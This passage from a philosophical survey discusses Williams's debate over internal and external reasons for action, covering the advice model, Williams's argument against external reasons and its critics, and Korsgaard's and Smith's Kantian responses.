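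An internalist might deny that Archie has a reason to stay away. It would be good if Archie stayed away, but perhaps a consideration he can't appreciate is not a reason for him. Robertson thinks this answer is less credible in Nate's case. Nate reasons perfectly well, and Schroeder points out that if he loved poker, a poker game in the living room would be a reason for him to go in. It seems arbitrary to treat the party differently.

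### The ideal self as an adviser

Smith's repair was to treat the rational self as an adviser rather than an example to follow. On this advice model, we ask what the calm man would want the angry man to do, given how angry he is, rather than what the calm man would do if he were on the court. He would want the angry man to leave. The model seems to help Nate too, since an adviser who knew about the party would want him to go into the living room.

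The adviser has to take some, but not all, of the person's psychology as given. If he took none of it as given, he would tell the angry man to shake hands, and if he took all of it, he might tell the man with the bottle to drink the petrol. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, proposes that the adviser should accept the limits of what the person can do and the person's unmotivated desires, which do not rest on other desires, but examine motivated desires, which do. Ruth wanted the shifts only to get a larger pension, so her adviser can dismiss that desire once he knows the facts about the pension. If she wants to see her daughter for its own sake, he has to accept that desire as part of her situation.

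Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, objects that the advice model is not a form of internalism. Internalists hold that reasons must be able to motivate, but Smith connects reasons to advice. The calm man wants the angry man to leave the court but has no desire to leave it himself, and the angry man may not want to leave either. Johnson thinks that if Smith restores the connection with motivation, he will return to the example model, which Johnson believes can handle Smith's cases anyway.

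Tubert replies that a good adviser considers what the person can recognise and respond to. If the calm man advises leaving because of the risk of violence, the angry man must be able to leave for that reason, even if he doesn't. This is a good answer for the squash player, but it seems to fail for Nate. If Nate went into the living room because he knew about the party, it would no longer be a surprise. Tubert would apparently have to say that Nate has no reason to go in, although the advice model seemed to handle his case well.

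Robertson tries to keep both the claim that Nate has a reason and the requirement that he be able to act on it. He argues that a person may be able to act on a reason under one description but not under another. If a trusted friend told Nate only that he would enjoy what was in the living room, he could go in because of that, and the party would make what the friend said true. Whether he would then be acting on the same reason depends on how much of a reason someone has to know about to act on it.

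Philip Pettit and Smith have used the advice model to defend external reasons. They suggest that an adviser might want someone to act on a consideration the person cannot recognise, and that this consideration would be an external reason. Tubert answers that the adviser would change his advice once he learned of this incapacity, just as he stops recommending a handshake when he learns about the player's temper. So she thinks the advice model supports only internal reasons.

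According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bedke raises a more basic question, which is why the ideal self would want anything about what the actual self does. The calm adviser might feel only embarrassment when he thought about the angry player. We could stipulate that he wants the player's life to go well, but not everyone cares about his own welfare. If the adviser's goodwill does not come from the player's S, it is unclear why an internalist should think that it affects the player's reasons. Letting the adviser reason only from what the player himself cares about, such as not hurting people, fits internalism better and explains why the advice should matter to the player. But then the player's reasons would depend only on his own concerns, and the adviser would only be a way of imagining how someone with a clear head would reason from them.

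## Williams's argument that there are no external reasons

An externalist can accept everything Williams wrote about the motivational set and sound deliberation, and add that people also have other reasons. On this view, Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he loves dancing, but the robber may have a reason not to rob banks even if that would serve nothing he cares about. Williams therefore needed a separate argument against external reasons. The one he gave in *Internal and external reasons* starts from the fact that reasons sometimes explain what people do. He did not number its steps, but we can set them out like this, using Owen Wingrave as the example.

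1. If something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. If the family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist because of the tradition.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he does intentionally. If Owen enlists, something must have moved him to do it.
3. An external reason statement can be true of someone who has no motive to act, so its truth alone cannot explain his action. According to the family, the statement about the tradition was already true while Owen was refusing, so it can't explain by itself why he later gives in.
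4. Something in the person's mind has to connect the reason with the action, and belief is the obvious candidate. Owen could enlist because he now believes that the tradition is a reason for him to do so.
5. A person who believes this already has a motive to act. An internal reason statement would now be true of Owen, so to find anything distinctive about external reasons we have to ask how he could come to believe in one.
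6. The externalist needs him to acquire the belief, and the motive with it, by considering the matter correctly. It is no use to her if moving speeches about the ancestors simply overwhelm him.
7. The external statement therefore implies that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to want to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
8. But Owen has no motive from which he could deliberate his way to enlisting. If he had one, he would have had an internal reason from the start.
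9. So external reason statements are false.

Williams allowed that a person can believe he has some reason to act without knowing what it is. Someone he trusts may have told him so, or he may remember having a reason but not what it was. Williams treated these as secondary cases, because in the basic case a person acts on some particular consideration, such as a tradition of military honour.

Williams also granted that believing something to be a reason motivates people, allowing for akrasia, or weakness of will, in which someone fails to do what he thinks he should. He could therefore allow that Owen's family might get him to enlist by convincing him that he had a reason to, but he argued that Owen could not reach this conviction by deliberating correctly.

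Williams saw great force in what he called Hume's basic point, but he thought the traditional question of whether reason can give rise to a motivation was unclear. Deliberation can obviously produce new motives, as it did when Ruth began by wanting a month in Lisbon and ended by wanting her brother to come home. But Williams denied that it could produce a motive with no rational relation to any motive the person already had.

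An externalist might reply that every rational person has a general disposition to do whatever he believes he has reason to do. Owen would then need no prior interest in the army, because this disposition would move him as soon as he accepted what his family said. Williams answered that this only puts off the problem. The disposition would explain why Owen's belief that he has a reason to enlist moves him, but not what that belief means or how it could be true.

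### False, unclear or bluff

Williams first wrote that it is very plausible that all external reason statements are false. A little later he described them, less definitely, as "false, or incoherent, or really something else misleadingly expressed". He thought an externalist must take these statements to mean that rational deliberation would move the person whatever his motives. He hesitated because they are false only if they mean this, and the Wingraves almost certainly don't mean it when they tell Owen that he has a reason to enlist.

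This is awkward for an externalist who thinks that the Wingraves are wrong about Owen but that other external statements are true. If she means the same thing by such statements as the Wingraves do, and they are not talking about rational deliberation, then her account of what the statements mean is probably wrong.

Williams suggested that people who seem to be giving external reasons are often making an optimistic internal claim, in the hope that the person they are talking about has some motive that will lead him to act. Sometimes they mean little more than that things would be better if he acted. But they talk about reasons because this suggests that he is being irrational, and Williams called that suggestion "bluff" once the speaker no longer makes any claim about where the person's own motives might lead.

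The accusation of bluff works only against externalists who want to call people irrational. An externalist could say instead that the robber has a reason he is too callous to appreciate. Finlay points out that in 1995 Williams agreed with McDowell that he had been wrong to treat "irrational" as the crucial word. Williams still insisted that a statement about Owen's reasons has to identify something special about Owen. If it only applies a general rule to him, it does not explain why he in particular has a reason. The externalist can answer that some general rules do give everyone a reason, so the question is again whether a reason must depend on the person's own motives.

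### What "can be motivated" means

Most commentators have attributed a shorter argument to Williams. Finlay, who doubts that Williams intended it, sets it out in four lines. In them, R is some consideration, such as the family tradition, A is any person, and φ is any act.

1. R is a reason for A to φ only if A, on coming to believe R, can be motivated to φ.
2. A can be motivated in this way only if something in A's S could bring it about.
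3. If R is an external reason for A to φ, nothing in A's S could bring it about.
4. Therefore there are no external reasons.

The conclusion follows only if "can be motivated" means the same thing in both premises. Someone can be motivated if he would be motivated under certain conditions, and Finlay argues that the two premises are plausible for different sets of conditions.

Let R be the fact that the robber's gun terrifies the bank clerk, and suppose that "can" means "would, if he were ideally rational". Many externalists accept the first line on this reading, because they think an ideally rational robber would care about the clerk's terror. The second line then becomes the claim that even an ideally rational robber would be moved by R only if something in the actual robber's S could bring this about. These externalists will reject that claim, since they may think the actual robber is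 less than ideally rational precisely because he doesn't care about the clerk's terror.

If "can" instead means "would, if he deliberated soundly from the motives he actually has", the second line looks much more plausible. But the first line then means that the clerk's terror is a reason for the robber only if he could reason his way to caring about it from what he already cares about, and nobody who believes in external reasons will grant that.

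The argument also changes with what S includes. Williams was liberal about its contents, but many readers think he meant only states like desires, which have an object that an action could serve. Others include any disposition to be moved by a belief. Combining these two readings of S with the two senses of "can" gives four versions of the argument, and Finlay collects objections to each.

| "Can be motivated" means | S contains only desire-like states | S contains every disposition to be moved |
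|---|---|---|
| would be, if ideally rational | An externalist will say that being rational may require a desire the person lacks | An externalist will say that being rational may require a disposition the person lacks |
| would be, after sound deliberation from actual motives | An externalist will say that a belief could move the person without any earlier desire | An externalist will say that the first line already denies external reasons |

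In the version that combines sound deliberation with desire-like states, Williams would be relying on the Humean theory of motivation. Even if true, that theory would not be enough. It implies that someone who acts after deliberating has a desire to act, but not that he had that desire, or any related one, before he began deliberating. Thinking about the clerk might simply cause the robber to start caring about her.

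In a short 1987 reply, later reprinted in Millgram's anthology, Brad Hooker was one of the first to object that Williams begged the question about rationality. Korsgaard had made a related complaint a year earlier. Williams says that the agent has no motive from which he could deliberate to the new one, but this is a problem only if correct deliberation must start from an existing motive. An externalist may think that the robber could deliberate correctly just by attending to the clerk's terror and recognising that it counts against what he is doing. Hooker also noticed that we could read Williams's internalist premise more weakly, as a claim about the motives someone would have if he were rational, which an externalist can accept without giving up anything.

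Williams's argument does not fail merely because his opponents reject this premise, but he needed to give them some ground for accepting it. In 1979 he mostly tried to shift the burden of proof, saying that the externalist had to explain what would count as a purely rational process leading to a new motive. That is a fair request, but her failure to meet it would not show that there is no such process.

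### Two meanings of "motivates"

Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, finds a mistake earlier in the argument, in the claim that only something that motivates a person can explain his intentional actions. This claim sounds obvious because we naturally take "something that motivates" to mean whatever in his mind causes him to act. But Williams has just said that external reasons can exist independently of a person's motivations, and by "motivations" he must mean elements of S that the action would serve. To be relevant to external reasons, the claim must be that only an element of S that an intentional action serves can explain that action, which is much less obvious.

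Cohon thinks it is probably false. In one of her examples, a man packs his lunch as he does every evening, although he knows he is going to a restaurant the next day. He makes the sandwich on purpose, and habit explains why, but it serves nothing he wants. In another, a woman gets up at a signal and works out a compound interest problem because a hypnotist has told her to. In a third, a voter picks Johnson because of his powerful personality, while believing that Smith would do the job better.

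Williams could answer some of these cases by counting habits and the voter's admiration for Johnson as part of S. Cohon does not claim that the cases show there are external reasons, since none of these people is acting very sensibly. An externalist would need an example in which someone acts rationally and no element of S explains the action.

She also thinks Williams begs the question here. Suppose a man squeezes a lemon into his tea, and we ask why. "Because it's a lemon" doesn't explain it unless we also know that he likes lemon, or thinks it will help his cold. If a consideration must explain an action on its own to be a reason, and only elements of S can explain actions, then external reasons are ruled out immediately and Williams did not need the rest of his argument. This objection seems too harsh, because Williams required only that a reason "figure in some correct explanation" of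 the action, and the fact that it was a lemon does figure in the explanation of why the man squeezed it. Williams then suggested that belief could allow an external reason to figure in an explanation too.

Cohon also defends Williams's demand that the motive for acting on an external reason come from rational deliberation. The demand can seem unfair, because desires that people did not reach by reasoning, such as a wish to hear a record or a sudden curiosity about a new dish, can still give them internal reasons. Cohon thinks Williams was entitled to treat the two kinds of reason differently. Before I wanted to hear the record, I had no internal reason to play it. But Owen is supposed to have had his external reason all along, so something other than his new motive must make it true that he had it. Williams suggested that this would have to be the fact that correct deliberation would have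 led him to enlist. Cohon allows that an externalist might find a better candidate.

Cohon's main objection to the final step is that Williams left it too vague what counts as sound deliberation. Williams thought this vagueness helped him, since it only means that people may have more internal reasons than we expected. But he also needs to show no rational process could give Owen a new motive without starting from an old one. If he can't say which processes are rational, he can't rule out that one of them, perhaps an exercise of imagination, would do this.

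An internalist could count the capacity for this kind of imagination as part of S, so that the resulting motive would have started from something in S. Cohon points out that if S includes enough, the two sides have little left to disagree about. Some of Williams's writing even suggests that S contains beliefs about reasons, in which case a philosopher who thinks that beliefs alone give people reasons would count as an internalist. If we restrict S to desires and aims, the disagreement is interesting again, but Williams's argument becomes less convincing.

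Still, she thinks Williams identified what externalists have to do. They must find considerations that would move any well-informed and rational person, whatever that person wanted. If someone is not moved, externalists must be able to identify his mistake in reasoning. In 1986 she did not know of anyone who had done this.

### Reasons as explanations

Finlay believes all these critics have attacked an argument Williams never gave. On his reading, Williams started from a view of what the word "reason" means, not from the premise that reasons must be able to motivate people. The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that we justify an action by citing the same beliefs and desires that explain it. When Williams wrote, many philosophers thought a single concept of a reason covered both justification and explanation.

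Williams could not simply adopt Davidson's view. What explains why the man with the bottle drinks petrol is not a reason for him to drink it, and people can fail to act on reasons they don't know about. In each case, what explains the person's action differs from what favours it because of his error or ignorance. Finlay thinks Williams therefore revised the view to exclude error and ignorance, so that to say R is a reason for A to φ is to say that R explains why A would be motivated to φ if he deliberated soundly.

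Williams also held that people can discover their own reasons by deliberating. On Finlay's reading, this means that a reason for Owen has to be an explanation that Owen himself could find. When Owen deliberates, he treats his loyalties and dislikes partly as evidence of what he would do if he thought clearly. An external reason would have to explain, without relying on anything in his S, why he would want to enlist. As Finlay reads him, Williams argues that there can be no such explanation, because what a person would be moved to do always depends partly on his desires and dispositions.

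Suppose Owen becomes convinced that his ancestors' service is a reason for him to enlist, and this conviction moves him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons explains why this does not make the conviction true. Owen's motivation shows that he responds to the thought that he has a reason, but not that his ancestors' service could move him without that thought. He could have come to believe, in the same way, that his ancestors' hats were a reason to enlist, and if he were disposed to act on whatever he took to be a reason, that belief would have moved him too. Finlay compares the externalist's strategy to Baron Munchausen's claim that he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

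This reading avoids the problems of the four-line argument. Williams does not need the Humean theory of motivation, and he can put any disposition into S. His repeated question about what a person comes to believe when he accepts an external reason is no longer a digression. His targets become philosophers such as Thomas Nagel, who held that people can recognise their reasons without first learning anything about their own psychology. Williams's 1995 remark that McDowell had set out the main argument is some evidence against this reading, since McDowell's version is usually taken as the standard one. Finlay replies that McDowell largely repeated Williams's own wording, which can fit either reading.

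This reading also makes Williams more ambitious than some of his defenders want, because it has him analysing what reasons are and not just giving a necessary condition for having one. Finlay thinks this analysis is probably the weakest part of the argument. Even if a reason is some kind of explanation, it might explain something other than why a person would act. Finlay suggests that it explains why to act, or why acting would be good in some respect. The Wingraves could then claim that the family tradition explains what would be good about enlisting, whether or not anything could make Owen want to. They might be wrong, but Owen's lack of interest would not be enough to show it, and we would have to argue with them about the value of family honour.

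Williams also needs to explain why the analysis refers to what someone would do if he had his facts right, and not to what he would do if he cared about morality. According to Finlay, Williams's answer depends on the purpose of statements about reasons, which is to influence the person we are talking to. An amoralist will feel no pressure if we tell her what she would do if she cared about morality, but anyone who deliberates wants to get the facts right.

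Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, objects that Williams did not argue for this last claim, although he demanded an argument from anyone who said that every rational person is committed to morality. Sobel adds that the claim would not be enough even if it were true. If every rational person wanted to see great works of art instead of cheap imitations, it would not follow that people deliberate soundly only when they are looking at great works of art. Similarly, a universal wish to be well informed might give everyone a reason to find things out, but it would not make being well informed part of sound deliberation. Sobel agrees with Williams that being well informed is part of sound deliberation, but thinks that internalists need a different argument to show this.

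### Desire-based reasons that nobody could act on

Sobel is a subjectivist, who thinks a person's reasons depend on what is in that person's S, so he is not an externalist of the usual kind. But he rejects the idea that a reason must be able to explain someone's acting on it, and he thinks other subjectivists should reject it too.

He begins by asking what this requirement means. It might mean only that the consideration would move the person in some possible situation. This is too weak to help Williams, since a woman with no interest in counting blades of grass could meet the requirement if brain surgery would give her that interest. We could rule out such cases by adding that the consideration must move her when she deliberates soundly from her actual S. But that condition is internalism itself, so Williams cannot use it to argue for internalism.

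Finlay's reading makes this less damaging. If Williams was analysing the concept of a reason, we should expect the analysis and internalism to amount to much the same thing. But Sobel also argues that the requirement is false, and if he is right, that is a problem for the analysis too.

People might be glad to have tried a distinctive taste once but never want to try it again. Someone who knows the taste would tell a friend who doesn't to try it, and the friend seems to have a reason to do so. The person who knows the taste no longer has that reason, and the friend can't be moved by what the taste is like because she doesn't know what it is like. Sobel calls a reason fragile if a person would lose it by becoming fully informed, and superfragile if nobody could have it and be moved by the consideration behind it at the same time. The reason to try the taste may be superfragile, and Nate's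 surprise party seems to be another example.

Sobel thinks fragile reasons are common, because making people fully informed requires changing them a great deal. A fully informed person would never want more information for himself, and he might pay a lot for a fine wine that tastes to the rest of us like a cheap one. Sobel therefore prefers to treat the informed self as an adviser, as Smith did with the squash player. If the adviser recommends the taste, the friend has a reason to try it, even if no version of her could both have this reason and be moved by it.

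Fragile reasons depend on a person's S, but Sobel points out that they count as external on Williams's official definition. They do not help the Wingraves' case, since an adviser who started from what Owen cares about would not advise him to join the army. If Sobel is right, they show that we can ask what makes it true that someone has a reason without asking whether the reason could move him. Sobel thinks philosophers should concentrate on the first question. On Groundhog Day, Americans take a groundhog's return to its hole as a sign of six more weeks of winter, not as the cause of the cold. A person's informed motives might likewise be a sign of her reasons, not what makes them her reasons.

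Williams's 2001 formulation may survive the example of the taste. It requires only a sound deliberative route to the act, and the friend can reason that she is curious and that people are usually glad to have tried it. She would be acting on what people say about the taste rather than on the taste itself, but she would still have a route. So an internalist might be able to drop the requirement that a reason could explain someone's acting on it, though he could then no longer use the argument Williams relied on most.

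### Reasons for belief

Williams mentioned in passing that reasons for action resemble reasons for belief, and externalists have used the resemblance against him. For example, a husband may have overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair but badly want it not to be true. His wishes don't weaken the reason this evidence gives him to believe in the affair, and the evidence could explain his belief if he came to accept the truth. So a reason for belief can apparently explain what someone believes without depending on what he wants, and an externalist will ask why reasons for action should be different.

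Elijah Millgram developed this comparison in 1996. New experiences can give people reasons to believe things they had no reason to believe before, and he argued that they can do something similar for action. In particular, an unexpected pleasure can reveal a reason that does not depend on anything a person already wanted or was disposed to want. Suppose Ruth drives a patient to a choir rehearsal, joins in because the choir is short of altos, and loves it. She had never cared about singing, and thinking about her old wishes would never have led her to a choir. She might naturally say that she has discovered a good reason to sing, not merely acquired a new taste.

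An internalist who puts all of a person's dispositions into S can reply that Ruth was disposed to enjoy singing all along, and that she has found out something about herself. If S contains only desires, the internalist can't make this reply, and Ruth is a better counterexample. But her case gives little support to the view that everybody has moral reasons. Singing gave Ruth a reason because she enjoyed it. If the robber sees the clerk's terror up close and feels nothing, experience has not revealed any reason to him, and an externalist must still explain why he has one.

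Internalists have two ways of answering the comparison with belief. Some extend their view to belief itself. They say that someone who doesn't want anything like the truth isn't really forming beliefs, or that believing what the evidence supports always serves something the believer wants. The second suggestion is doubtful, since the husband might be happier if he never found out. The first is more promising, but if wanting the truth is a condition of having beliefs, an externalist could try to argue in the same way that some moral concern is a condition of being a rational agent.

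Other internalists accept that reasons for belief are external and look for a difference between belief and action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one suggestion is that belief aims by its nature at the truth, while action aims at satisfying some desire. An externalist will probably think that this claim about action assumes what internalists are trying to prove.

The entry also describes Finlay's 2007 argument. When a rational person acts for a reason, she responds to it voluntarily. Behaviour is voluntary only if she aims at something, and on one theory of desire, aiming at something involves wanting it. So she can't respond to a reason without a desire. An externalist can say that recognising the reason gives her the desire. Finlay's internalist answers that we can't choose what to desire, so acquiring the desire would not be a voluntary response to the reason, and neither would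 the action it led to. This might explain why belief is different, because people don't usually believe things voluntarily. But it is not clear that a response to a reason for action has to be voluntary at every stage, even though a response to evidence doesn't have to be voluntary at all.

Julia Markovits, who defends a form of internalism, proposed a different contrast in 2011. Some beliefs are plausibly foundational, meaning that a person can be justified in holding them without deriving them from other beliefs. If I have a headache, for example, I don't need to infer that I have one. Reasons for belief may therefore ultimately rest on beliefs that don't depend on what else we believe. Markovits argues that reasons for action have no equally plausible foundation, since it is much harder to find an aim that someone has a reason to pursue whatever else he cares about. Externalists could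 answer her by finding such an aim, and avoiding one's own future agony seems a promising candidate.

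## Korsgaard, Smith and motives that rationality itself requires

Cohon wrote in 1986 that she knew of nobody who had found a consideration that would move every well-informed, rational person. Kantians think they can find one. They can agree with Williams that a reason must be able to move the person who has it, but argue that rationality itself requires some motives. The robber would then have a reason to leave the bank clerk alone, because everyone, including him, has the relevant motive already or would acquire it by deliberating soundly.

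Christine Korsgaard (1986) made room for this position in the same year. Her paper *Skepticism about practical reason* distinguished two doubts about whether reason can direct action. Content scepticism is the doubt that principles of reason tell us anything about what to choose. Kant's categorical imperative, for instance, tells people to act only on principles they could will as laws for everyone, and Korsgaard mentions the common suspicion that this test doesn't rule anything out. Motivational scepticism is the doubt that reason can move people to act. A motivational sceptic might grant that reason condemns robbery, but deny that this could stop anyone who had no relevant desire.

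Korsgaard thinks motivational scepticism has no force of its own, because it always rests on content scepticism. Russell reconstructs her argument in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. It starts from what she calls the internalism requirement, that claims about reasons "must be capable of motivating rational persons". The argument goes like this, with the robber as the example.

1. A consideration is a reason only if it can motivate people in so far as they are rational.
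2. So if the clerk's terror leaves the robber cold, either it is not a reason for him or he is not responding rationally to it.
3. If reason includes a principle that condemns terrifying people for money, then her terror is a reason for him to stop, and his indifference is irrational.
4. A sceptic who infers from his indifference that he has no reason must therefore assume that reason includes no such principle, and this assumption is content scepticism.

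### Ruth's ticket

The argument depends on the possibility that someone knows they have a reason and still fails to respond to it. Korsgaard calls this true irrationality and thinks it can happen even when the reason depends on the person's own desires.

Suppose Ruth still wants to spend May in Lisbon. She knows the train will sell out on Friday, she has the money, and there is nothing she would rather do with it. Friday passes and she doesn't book. David Hume allowed that we can call an action irrational if it rests on a false belief about what exists or about how to get what we want, but Ruth has made neither mistake. He would have to say that she didn't really want to go, or that she wanted something else more. Korsgaard thinks this is sometimes untrue, because grief, rage or illness can stop a person from responding to a reason she recognises. If Ruth's closest friend died that week,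 her grief may explain why she didn't book, but she still had a reason to. We can even imagine a creature that could always work out how to achieve its ends but never felt any inclination to act on the answer.

Cullity and Gaut (1997), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on practical reason, note that the objection to Hume works even if true irrationality has never occurred, because such a failure would clearly be irrational if it did occur. They also point out that the rule Ruth breaks, which requires her either to take some acceptable means to her end or to give up the end, applies to her whether or not she cares about it. Followers of Hume therefore have to accept at least one requirement of reason that does not depend on a desire to comply with it. They can add that the reasons it gives people still depend on their ends, since Ruth would have no reason to book if she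 had no wish to see Lisbon.

The example is a much bigger problem for Hume than for Williams. Williams can say that Ruth has a reason to book because a sound deliberative route leads from her wish to booking the ticket, even if grief prevents her from following it. He never held that people have only the reasons that actually move them. But the example shows that we can't conclude that the robber has no reason just because he is indifferent. We first have to know whether a rational person in his place would be indifferent too.

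### Cold flames

Russell objects that Korsgaard has not explained how reason could move anyone without the help of a desire. She can explain why it sometimes fails to by pointing to things like grief, but when it succeeds, she says only that the person is rational. She thinks this is enough because we don't look for a psychological mechanism to explain why a rational person believes the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell answers that believing something does not set a body in motion, and the sceptic is puzzled about how reason could do that.

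Russell compares Korsgaard to someone who claims that there are cold flames, which set things alight without heat. Asked how, this person replies that cold flames must ignite anything flammable, since otherwise it wouldn't be flammable, and that any failure will have some explanation, such as damp. This does not explain how a flame could burn anything without heat. Russell concludes that Korsgaard begs the question by assuming that principles of pure reason would satisfy the internalism requirement, when the sceptic was asking whether they could.

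Russell is right that Korsgaard offers no mechanism, but the Humean explanation also leaves something unexplained. Ruth's desire for Lisbon leads her to book a ticket only if she is disposed to take the means to her ends, and Humeans usually take this disposition for granted. This is reasonable, because almost everyone obviously has it. It is much less obvious that everyone is disposed to respond to moral principles, so a Kantian can't take that for granted. Korsgaard's argument prevents the sceptic from winning just by citing the robber, but it gives us no reason to think that the robber is irrational.

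### A limiting case

Korsgaard thought Williams wrongly assumed that a motivational set (S) contains only ends and desires. If every rational person's S also contains the capacity to respond to principles of reason, a sound deliberative route might lead from that capacity to moral action.

Williams readily accepted this as a possibility. He replied that if the constraints of morality were part of everybody's S, "every correct moral reason will be an internal reason". Internalism would still be true, and the Kantian result would be a limiting case of it, in which moral reasons would not vary from person to person, because everyone would share the motive they depend on.

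Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, thinks Williams misunderstood Korsgaard. We might call a reason internal because it can engage one of the agent's motives, or because it would not be a reason if the agent lacked that motive. As Velleman reads Korsgaard, moral reasons are internal only in the first, weaker sense. If the robber lost all moral motivation, he would still have a reason to spare the clerk, but he would be too irrational to respond to it. Velleman therefore counts her as an externalist in Williams's terms, although she would not call herself one.

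This dispute is partly about labels. A Kantian can accept Williams's 2001 formulation and disagree with him only about why it holds. She may think there is a deliberative route to sparing the clerk because reason already requires that act.

In either case, she has to show that reason does require it. Williams remarked that anyone who builds morality into the idea of rational deliberation "cannot get that conclusion for nothing". Velleman points out that Korsgaard did not try to, since she said her conception of practical reason would need an ultimate justification. He also explains why that justification is hard to provide. Nobody would deny that a rational person is inclined to do whatever she has most reason to do, but this tells her as little as a player learns from being told that the object of the game is to win. The Kantian needs to name something in particular and show that it is irrational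 not to care about it.

### Practical identity

Korsgaard's own attempt, in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the fact that human beings can think about their own desires.

1. An animal simply acts on its desires. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act.
2. To answer, she needs a principle. She can't just accept one that someone else imposes on her, because she can ask why she should follow it. So she has to act on a principle that she regards as her own.
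3. Which principles she regards as her own depends on her practical identity. This is a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend or a good doctor.
4. She could give up almost any of these identities. Ruth will soon stop being a bus driver. But without any identity she would have no reasons, and could not act at all. She needs one because she is human, meaning a creature that has to act for reasons.
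5. If she treats anything as a reason, she must therefore value her own humanity, since her reasons ultimately come from it.
6. Other people are human in the same sense, so she must value their humanity too.

Korsgaard argues from the need for an identity to the value of humanity in a passage that appears in Philosophy News' *If you had no normative conception of your identity*. The passage ends with the claim that "Enlightenment morality is true."

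This theory explains the Wingraves rather well. When they tell Owen that he must enlist because he is a Wingrave, they are appealing to an identity. A cousin who values himself as a member of a military family may have an obligation to join the army. Owen does not value himself that way, so he has no such obligation. If the last steps of the argument succeed, Korsgaard can side with Owen against his family and still side with the clerk against the robber, because the robber can abandon his identity as a robber but not his identity as a human being.

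Korsgaard's argument depends almost entirely on its last steps, because nothing before them gives the robber a reason to care about anyone else. Korsgaard admits that a person could satisfy the demand for a principle of her own by thinking of herself as the steward of her own interests, which would make her an egoist. She could even treat whatever desire she has at the moment as her law.

It is doubtful that we must value our humanity merely because it is the source of our reasons. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, which takes up criticisms by Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton, describes her as holding that rational beings confer value on the projects they adopt. But a thing can confer a status without having it, as a monarch does when signing a bill into law. Korsgaard later argued more persuasively, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, that when we treat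 what is good for us as good absolutely, and so as worth pursuing, we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. Someone who goes to a lot of trouble to protect his interests because they are his does seem to think he matters.

Even so, the robber can say that his humanity matters to him and the clerk's matters to her. Korsgaard replies that reasons are public by nature, so he can't hear the clerk's pleas as mere noise. But he can understand her pleas, and agree that she has an excellent reason to want him to leave, without accepting that he has any reason to go. This is the most serious gap in the argument, because a person who values only his own humanity still has reasons and can still act.

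### Would everyone end up wanting the same things?

Michael Smith's 1994 argument begins with the idea that a person has a reason to do what he would want himself to do if he were fully informed and had resolved the conflicts among his desires. The ideal self is an adviser here, as in the squash player's case. The argument does not require anyone to start by valuing himself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on internal and external reasons explains, Smith was optimistic that if everyone became fully informed and resolved these conflicts, they would all arrive at the same desires, whatever they had wanted at the beginning.

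If Smith was right, the robber's reasons would not depend on his actual character. The robber's ideal self and the clerk's would agree about what someone in the robber's position should do, and presumably they would want him to put down the gun. This would also satisfy Williams's condition, because a sound deliberative route would lead to this conclusion from any S.

The argument depends entirely on the prediction that people would converge. Centuries of argument have brought most people to agree that slavery is wrong, but nearly all of them already cared about suffering and wanted to be able to justify themselves to others, and the arguments relied on these concerns. Their agreement is therefore little evidence that someone who never had these concerns would converge too.

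If the robber ultimately wants only his own comfort, he could learn everything about the clerk's terror and remain indifferent. Only one desire matters to him, so he has no conflict to resolve. When Ruth refused to drive patients from a single street, she already wanted to help patients, and a demand for coherence could extend this concern to the people she had left out. The robber has no concern for others to extend. Richard Joyce, who accepts Smith's account of reasons, rejects the prediction on similar grounds, since the desires people end up with depend on those they started with.

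Smith could answer that the robber's preference for his own comfort over the clerk's is just as arbitrary as Ruth's exception. Hume would have disagreed, because he thought that reason would not forbid him to let the whole world perish to spare his finger a scratch. A person could hold that preference consistently. If we stipulated that coherence requires treating everyone's comfort alike, we would be requiring the robber to care about the right things, not only to reason well from what he cares about. Smith has since abandoned the argument from convergence.

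### From one's own ends to other people's

Julia Markovits tries to reach a similar conclusion without predicting what anyone would end up wanting. According to a review of her book *Moral Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she places herself in Williams's tradition and holds that people's reasons depend on the ends they already have. She also argues that everyone has moral reasons, whatever their other motives.

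Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, sets out Markovits's argument. Markovits begins with the claim that whatever a person values after reasoning well gives her reasons, and then asks what explains this. It would be arbitrary and dogmatic for someone to say only that she has a reason to eat pomegranates if she values them and a reason to play the board game Parcheesi if she values that, without connecting the two. Markovits also rejects the more systematic answer that what I value gives me reasons and what you value gives you reasons. She thinks the only coherent explanation is that things matter because they matter to us, and we matter. But if I matter because I am a person who values things, so do you, and what you value must give me reasons too. On this view, if the robber values his own ends, he is committed to caring about the clerk's.

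Sobel agrees with Markovits that reasons depend on what agents value, and he thinks her argument succeeds or fails with her rejection of the systematic answer. That answer is agent-relative, meaning that my valuing something gives reasons to me but not necessarily to anyone else. Markovits replies that a genuine reason must be one that outsiders can recognise. Sobel accepts this but denies that it helps her. A stranger can see why Ruth's love for her daughter gives Ruth a reason to visit her, without himself acquiring a reason to visit.

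Markovits also suspects that we can recognise a parent's reason to benefit his own child only if we think there is value for everyone in parents doing this. Sobel points out that she gives no argument for this, and a suspicion can't show that people who don't share it are incoherent. Her last objection is that someone who cared only about collecting stamps, and dismissed everything other people valued, would lack humility. This seems fair against a collector who thinks that everybody has a reason to value stamps and that nobody else's values count. But a collector who holds the agent-relative view doesn't dismiss other people's values, since he thinks they give those people reasons just as stamps give him reasons.

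He could be a kind of egoist that Cullity and Gaut describe, who accepts that everyone has reasons to promote their own interests but would prefer other people not to act on them. He applies the same theory of reasons to everyone. Kantians will say that he must also be able to will that everyone act on those reasons, but consistency alone doesn't seem to require this.

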